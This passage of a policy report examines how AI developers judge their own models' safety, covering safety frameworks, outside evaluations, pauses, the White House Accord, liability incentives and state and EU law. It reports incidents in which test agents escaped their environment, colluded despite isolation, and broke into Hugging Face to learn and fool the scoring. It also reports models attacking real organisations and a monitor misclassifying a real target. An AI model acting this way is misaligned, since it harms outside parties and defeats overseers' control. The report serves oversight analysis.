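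Neither company's transparency page includes a count of refusals, and users who are refused an answer often have nothing to appeal. They can reword the question, use a different chatbot or give up. Some probably conclude that the answer was dangerous when the filter made a mistake.

Filters can raise fewer false alarms without missing more abuse. In November OpenAI released a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the old one while finding about as many that showed abuse. If so, at least 48 of every 100 images the old tool flagged were false alarms. The new one still makes mistakes. At fal, which tested the tool, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material,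 so a flag shouldn't be enough to accuse anyone of a crime.

OpenAI has disclosed less about the software it uses to guess whether a user is under 18. Accounts that the software classifies as belonging to teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. Adults misclassified as teenagers can restore their access by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing how many adults have to do so.

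## How do AI developers judge their own models?

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough. The developer sets the standard, runs most of the tests and interprets the results itself. The people a mistake would hurt usually learn about the decision afterwards. Large developers explain how they make this decision in a safety framework, a document that states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them.

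### From a threshold to a release

The frameworks differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps.

1. The developer names an ability that worries it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human help.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which the model needs stronger safeguards or work on it has to stop.
3. It tests the model, mostly on exercises that stand in for the real danger.
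4. Its staff read the results and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.
5. Its leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until the risks have been "sufficiently" reduced. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

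GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. It stepped up testing of its safeguards and later released the model.

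The framework allows a release despite a "Critical" rating if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Still, OpenAI was cautious in acting on a danger it could not rule out, when it could have waited for proof.

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in a recent decision about biology. It has a lower threshold for models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

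A company's verdict that its model is not dangerous is harder to trust than a verdict that it is, partly because the first saves the company money and partly because a model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a success. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and the model completed the attack in three. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures.

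### What outside testers found

On 1 December the institute published results from a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over the simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

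The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no one was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another outside evaluator, leaves slightly more doubt about OpenAI's rating. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI may therefore have rated Astra slightly too high, which is safer than rating it too low.

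The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so the result shows what Astra could do if its safeguards failed. It doesn't show how likely the safeguards are to fail, which OpenAI's decision to release the model depended on. The outside evidence is strong on how dangerous Astra could be but much weaker on whether OpenAI was right to release it.

OpenAI and UK AISI have also described Astra's behaviour differently. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's announcement praised the model for "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently". In September, UK AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks on other people's software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both descriptions could be accurate if Astra behaves well in most situations and badly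 in the kind UK AISI simulated. But a customer who read only the announcement wouldn't know about the simulated attacks.

### An investigation on the company's terms

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

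OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Safety frameworks mainly address whether a model is safe to release, a question that therefore never arose.

OpenAI invited two groups to investigate: Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected the usual explanation, summarised by The Decoder, that they broke in to steal the answers. A company that believed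 that explanation might have responded by guarding the answers better, which would not have solved the problem.

METR could do this because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, leaving out earlier misbehaviour in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other questions that the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went and how good the company's own investigation was.

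The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting. It stands by its findings, which seem credible because they are unflattering to OpenAI. But the findings are about the agents, and METR had no mandate to judge the company.

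### Anthropic revises its own verdict

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise.

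In September Anthropic withdrew that verdict. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and which it found while gathering records for METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

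Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favourable verdict when nobody had forced it to. But the revision shows how much a company's first account can change after more careful thought. Preparing for an outside investigation improved the evidence before the investigation began.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search of about 141,000 records found six test runs in which Claude attacked a real organisation, or one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Running more of the old tests would not have revealed the behaviour, because it was common in a situation that Anthropic had never thought to test.

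One of Anthropic's new monitoring tools would also have missed the worst incident, because Claude's reasoning led the tool to classify the target as simulated, much the same mistake Anthropic had made in July.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, so an outside verdict may follow. The terms look better than those it had at OpenAI. METR has eight weeks, with the option of more, and can look at records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with it.

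But involving outsiders doesn't remove the risk of accidents. An outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

### Scoring the promises

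Some researchers have checked whether companies kept their promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The commitments included outside testing, security and sharing information about risks.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring sheet based on the commitments to grade all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy of a model. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

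The researchers could score only what was public, and some firms may have had good reasons to keep their defences private, so a zero doesn't prove that a company's security is bad. The scores are better evidence of whether an outsider could confirm that a company had kept its word, and on security an outsider usually couldn't.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean every firm became more secretive. They found that companies were least open about their training data,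 the computing power they use and the effects of their models after release.

A high score on either measure mainly means that outsiders will have something to check, not that the developer is safe. OpenAI had the best record on the 2023 commitments, and a year later its agents broke into another company. OpenAI might still be more careful than rivals that disclose less, or it might just have more to disclose.

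### Three dismissals

A company's judgment of its models also depends on whether its staff feel able to disagree. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

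The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In their letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

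Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers shared or which policy they allegedly broke. Both sides could be partly right. A company with valuable secrets needs to enforce confidentiality, and the three may have broken a real rule. But even a justified dismissal could make the remaining staff more guarded with the next outside investigator, who will need their help. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this problem by giving staff advance permission to share confidential information, which seems sensible for any company that invites investigators in.

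Another dispute had arisen in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded" the team and that the researchers leading the work all reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the staff assessing these risks now work for the managers preparing a release, they can object to it less easily than a separate team could, though the new arrangement could work just as well.

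### Can a company stop itself?

OpenAI showed in August that it can stop some of its training, at least briefly. It announced a two-week pause and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that he considered the effort legitimate (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

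OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping future runs. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, as Fortune (2026) reported. Making a pause the default when staff are unsure is a considerable improvement on what happened in July, but the rule only helps if the tools detect the problem.

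OpenAI soon began a second, broader pause, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

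These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Stopping work on its best models for 11 days must have cost OpenAI a good deal, and no known law required it. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, while the company was under intense public scrutiny, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to start again. The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for a week or two, but we can infer little from them about what it would do if its own test results justified a year-long pause while its rivals kept going.

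### The White House Accord

On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee at each company to review the reports. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding". The accord states no penalty for a company that breaks it, but says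 that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced these:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Create its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
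| Have basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The last commitment is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by then, in the White House's words quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are more specific. They should monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and ensure that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways, a failure that occurred at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

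The accord's supporters see it as a way to improve safety without slowing innovation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of the critics NPR quoted, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

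NPR also notes that the companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to. The auditor and the dates are new, and they could matter a good deal if the auditors see more than METR saw at OpenAI and publish what they find. The December announcement doesn't require the auditors to publish anything. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, so the auditor may not be independent.

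The federal government also reviews new models, but this process is voluntary too, and Axios reported in August that its details were not public. When Trump signed an order on such reviews in June, OpenAI's head of global affairs said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", according to Fortune (2026). So far, California, New York and the European Union have done more on such frameworks than the federal government has.

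### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act bind the largest developers, or soon will. The EU act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk".

| Law | Status | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
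| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

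The American laws let companies set their own thresholds. A developer in California decides what level of model ability is dangerous and what safeguards to apply, but once it has published its framework, breaking it can be illegal. The state's attorney general can then sue, which makes the framework stronger than a voluntary promise. The threat of a lawsuit could also tempt companies to write vaguer frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risks "sufficiently".

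The EU goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks, even if their own frameworks don't. An official code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European Commission has had the power to impose such fines only since August, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power.

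It is less clear how well these laws cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, applies to released models and covers internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack might fit that description, but the rule would do little good unless the company recognised the danger before the incident. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case may give a court its first chance to examine how a developer judged the safety of a model it never released.

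SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk, but only if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so the law might not have helped Korbak even if his account of his dismissal is right.

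## Where does the comparison between platforms and AI developers hold, and where does it fail?

Reviewers at OpenAI decide whether a user poses an "imminent and credible" risk, and reviewers at Google decide whether a newspaper story is "no longer relevant". Neither phrase settles a hard case, so the people who apply it make part of the rule. AI developers resemble platforms in several other ways, but the resemblance is weakest when a developer decides whether to release a new model.

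### What they have in common

AI developers have more freedom than Google because they write the vague phrases themselves. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) called AI developers' content policies "paper-thin". OpenAI's guidelines ran to slightly over 1,000 words, while Meta had roughly 80 pages of public standards for its social media. Length is a crude measure, and Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which interprets Meta's standards. Still, a short rule leaves more for the company to decide later.

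Safety frameworks leave even more to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve frameworks in which developers argue that their own practices keep the risk acceptable. A developer can rewrite its framework, whereas Google can't amend the Google Spain judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) follows a series of revisions since version 1.0 in September 2023. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it's hard to hold a company to a rule it can change.

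Companies in both industries also hold the evidence and publish mostly totals, which can look good because the company chose what to count. Ravi Iyer, who used to count reports of bullying and hate speech at Meta, gives an example in the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). His colleagues could get the numbers fairly low, partly because Meta had defined what counted as hate speech, but users kept reporting harm that the definition missed. An AI developer has the same problem when it counts violations of its own usage policy.

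Finally, both platforms and AI developers make mistakes that partly harm others. When YouTube wrongly lets a stranger claim a song, the musician loses the revenue, and when an AI agent breaks into another firm's network, that firm has to deal with the damage.

### Four differences

Bans and police referrals share features with both of the other categories, so giving them their own column makes the differences easier to see.

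| | Removals and delistings | Bans and referrals | Model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company judges | Other people's material | Its users' behaviour | Its own product |
| Number of decisions | Billions a year | Millions of bans, hundreds of referrals | Few |
| Can it undo a mistake? | Usually | Usually for a ban, often not for a referral | Sometimes |
| Does the person harmed know? | If their own request or post is refused | A banned user does; a reported one may not | Often only afterwards |

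Google has little to gain or lose from a page about a stranger's debts, so it can at least try to judge it impartially. A developer deciding whether its own model is safe has a stake in the answer. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, points out that social media amplified what users posted, while AI systems "generate, decide and act". A former member of Meta's AI safety staff makes a similar point in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. A social network stores, ranks and recommends posts in separate steps, and can intervene at each one. With a chatbot, a model the company built does all of this at once.

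Referrals are less clear-cut, because a violent conversation includes the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. If the Brazilian farmer's lawyer is right that OpenAI handed over only the user's messages, the company withheld the part that could have embarrassed it. There may be an innocent explanation, but OpenAI had a conflict of interest that Google never faces when it reviews a newspaper article.

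The number of decisions affects how much anyone can learn from them. Reviewers could estimate Anthropic's error rate for bans to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 10,000, if they could tell which bans were wrong. There are too few releases to do the same. Suppose a developer has released 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. Even if every release had carried a 9.5% chance of one, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. Developers could therefore publish a useful error rate for bans, but even a completely open developer couldn't publish one for releases. It would have to rely on tests and near misses, which are more common but provide less direct evidence.

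Some mistakes are also permanent. Google can put a link back, although a news story may have lost most of its readers by then. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, or undo a death. A delay is usually easier to reverse, since a model held back in March can be released in April. This is a good reason, though not a conclusive one, to demand more certainty before a release than before a takedown. A delay can also do permanent harm if patients die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped find.

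The last difference is smaller than it looks. Someone whose delisting request Google refuses can complain, while the people an AI release puts at risk can't. But most of the people who lose out when Google wrongly grants a request can't complain either.

Campaigners have tried to fill that gap in court. On 12 November four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and say that the threat from these models has forced them to divert resources from other work. That injury is an odd basis for a lawsuit about a danger to everybody, and it shows how poorly ordinary litigation suits people who haven't been hurt yet.

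### When does it pay to hold a model back?

The removal threshold from the start of this report needs one change to fit a release. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, D the company's cost if it delays a safe model, and H the total harm if it releases an unsafe one. The company bears only a share of that harm, s. Releasing the model then has an expected cost to the company of psH, and holding it back costs (1 − p)D. It does better by holding back when

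psH > (1 − p)D,

which rearranges to

p > D / (D + sH).

Take D = 50 and H = 1,000, in any unit of money. The threshold depends heavily on s.

| Share of the harm the company bears | It holds back if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |

A company that bears 5% of the harm would therefore release a model with a 40% chance of being unsafe, even though the expected harm would be 400 and a delay would cost it 50. This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless or dishonest.

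The 4.8% in the top row isn't exactly the right threshold for society either. Some of the business a company loses through delay goes to a rival, which is no loss to the public. If that business made up half of D, the threshold would be 2.4%. But customers also lose the use of the model while they wait, and if that added 100 to the full D, the threshold would be 13%. Both thresholds are still far below 50%.

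The value of s depends on the size of the accident. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that a company's liability stops at what it can pay and the victims absorb the rest. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company able to pay $800 billion would bear 5% of a loss that size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is less concerned about bankruptcy because Alphabet and Microsoft, for example, could easily absorb a $20 billion liability, though he thinks many AI start-ups could not. The two views are compatible because they concern losses of very different sizes, with Friedman's $16 trillion being 800 times Trout's $20 billion.

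In the example, a company that bears 5% of a harm of 1,000 pays 50. If 50 is all it has, it also pays 50 for a harm of a million, and its threshold stays at 50%. Because of this cap, the company has no financial reason to be more careful with a more dangerous model once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in this range, where compensation isn't feasible. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise notes that nobody could enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe.

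Lawmakers could lower s further. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes a bill that would protect developers that publish a safety plan from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach reduced serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Under such a law, a developer that was careless but not reckless could be liable for a small accident but not for one large enough to meet the bill's thresholds.

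Fixed penalties don't make up the difference. Illinois has since passed a law, supported by both companies, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, according to the Daily Herald. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### The direction of the error depends on who pays

How strictly a company enforces rules is likely to depend on how much money it loses by enforcing them. A platform loses only a few dollars by taking down a lawful video, so it is likely to remove too many videos over copyright. An AI developer can lose a large part of its business by holding back a release, so it is likely to be too lenient about what it releases.

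Meta is a useful check because removing some material costs it almost nothing, while removing other material loses it a great deal of money. Internal documents that Reuters obtained, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, show that Meta banned advertisers it suspected of fraud only when its software was at least 95% certain, and charged likely fraudsters below that level more for their ads. Under the original formula, a 95% threshold means acting as though wrongly banning an advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. By contrast, a platform facing a copyright notice may act on a 3% chance.

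According to the documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, while the expected penalties were up to $1 billion. The documents also suggest Meta was more lenient with advertisers who spent more. It could block a small advertiser after eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts. In China, a special team cut banned ads' share of Meta's advertising revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

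Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view", that it had always meant the China team to be temporary and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Leaked papers can mislead, but the gap between eight flags and 500 is hard to explain by anything except money, since fraud by a big advertiser presumably hurts more people.

### Bans, referrals and releases

Banning a user costs an AI developer a subscription at most, and nothing if the account was free, so developers are likely to ban too many people. The increase in Anthropic's bans and successful appeals in 2026 fits this prediction, but an increase in abuse could also explain it. A better test would compare free accounts with large business customers. If AI developers behave like Meta, they give business customers more warnings than free users before closing an account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the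 figures needed to check this.

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge have made it legally riskier for OpenAI not to refer people to the police. If the comparison holds, OpenAI referred too few people before the lawsuits and now refers too many. Its looser referral criteria fit that prediction, but a conscientious company would also reconsider its criteria after eight deaths, even if nobody sued.

Releases offer clearer support. Anthropic used to promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, mainly on the grounds that the risk depends on what every developer does, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.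 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on his blog thezvi, appreciated the honesty but concluded that Anthropic would now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. A promise to stop is easy to make when the dangerous models are years away, and Anthropic dropped this one as those models came closer.

There is also some evidence that AI developers restrain themselves. According to eWeek, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development, a cost it said it wouldn't pass on directly to customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had far more powerful models than any they had released and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. A company that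 cared only about revenue might have released them anyway.

A company may lose less than it seems by withholding a model, though, because its own researchers can still use it. The company keeps part of the value, which makes D smaller. If D fell from 50 to 10, the threshold at which a company bearing 5% of the harm would withhold the model would fall from 50% to 17%. The same reasoning implies that developers will be fairly careful about what they release and too relaxed about what they use internally. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, which fits that prediction well. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

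### Why companies might be more careful than this

The formula includes only money, but companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation. A developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers, staff and political support. However, some of that damage would fall on its rivals. Trout compares this to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and regards the industry's reputation as a collective action problem, in which each company has too little reason to protect a reputation they all share.

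Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also doubts that liability drives these decisions. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, the race for customers (a large D) matters more than a small s. The prediction of leniency would still hold, but making companies pay for more of the harm would do less to correct that leniency.

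Lawsuits should matter more to AI developers than they did to social media companies. In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect chatbots to have no such protection. Forum AI reports that in a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, a federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product and rejected the company's free-speech defence. The case settled in early 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

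This objection is strong where there is an identifiable victim, and developers may well become too cautious about what chatbots tell teenagers. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company can pay only so much, and for harm that nobody can trace to one model. Liability may not change behaviour even where the company can pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies AI to other firms. When the provider becomes liable for accidents at those firms, it can pass the cost on through higher fees, and everyone's spending on safety stays the same.

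Staff can also put pressure on a company, since a developer would lose its lead if its best researchers left. Some employees were worried enough to talk to Mills, a reporter, and some people inside the companies want training to stop altogether. But many of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests they doubt their own influence. The three dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them, are unlikely to have encouraged others to speak up.

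The remaining possibility is that the people in charge sincerely want to avoid doing harm. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and gave the example of delaying part of a recent model's training to improve security. Sincerity can make a large difference. If a company bears 5% of the harm but cares about other people's losses a fifth as much as its own, it acts as though it bore 24%, and its threshold falls from 50% to about 17%.

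But a sincere company can also persuade itself to go ahead with a release. If a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, holding back prevents little of the harm. If a release would add only 200 to the damage instead of 1,000, even a company that cared about every victim as much as itself would hold back only when the risk was above 20%, rather than 4.8%. This is essentially Anthropic's argument for changing its policy. It isn't a bad one, but every developer can make it about the others. Friedman quotes Musk as saying he dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

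A well-intentioned company can also misjudge p, and Trout lists overconfidence among the industry's likely problems. One developer's mistake is enough for a dangerous model to be released. If five developers each build an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases its model.

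## What would make self-policing more reliable?

A developer can mean well and still release a dangerous model, so it matters who can check or overrule its decisions. One option is to hold the company to its own public pledges. Other options rely on an independent board, outside auditors, or a public regulator and the courts.

### Public pledges

Pledges have the advantage that a company can rewrite its rules in weeks, and its staff usually know more about its models than any official does. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when Anthropic commits itself to a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can correct such a list fairly easily, but a legislature may need years.

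Platforms have sometimes used this freedom well. Google cut its median time for a delisting decision from 85 days to six without waiting for lawmakers to define "irrelevant". But Meta used it to disband the team that had halved the share of its advertising revenue in China coming from banned ads. A company that can change its rules quickly can also drop them, and the rules that cost it money are most at risk.

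Pledges also leave the company to notice and report its own failures. Fortune (2026) points out that nobody detected the break-ins by Anthropic's models when they happened, and that nothing guarantees the public will hear about the next one.

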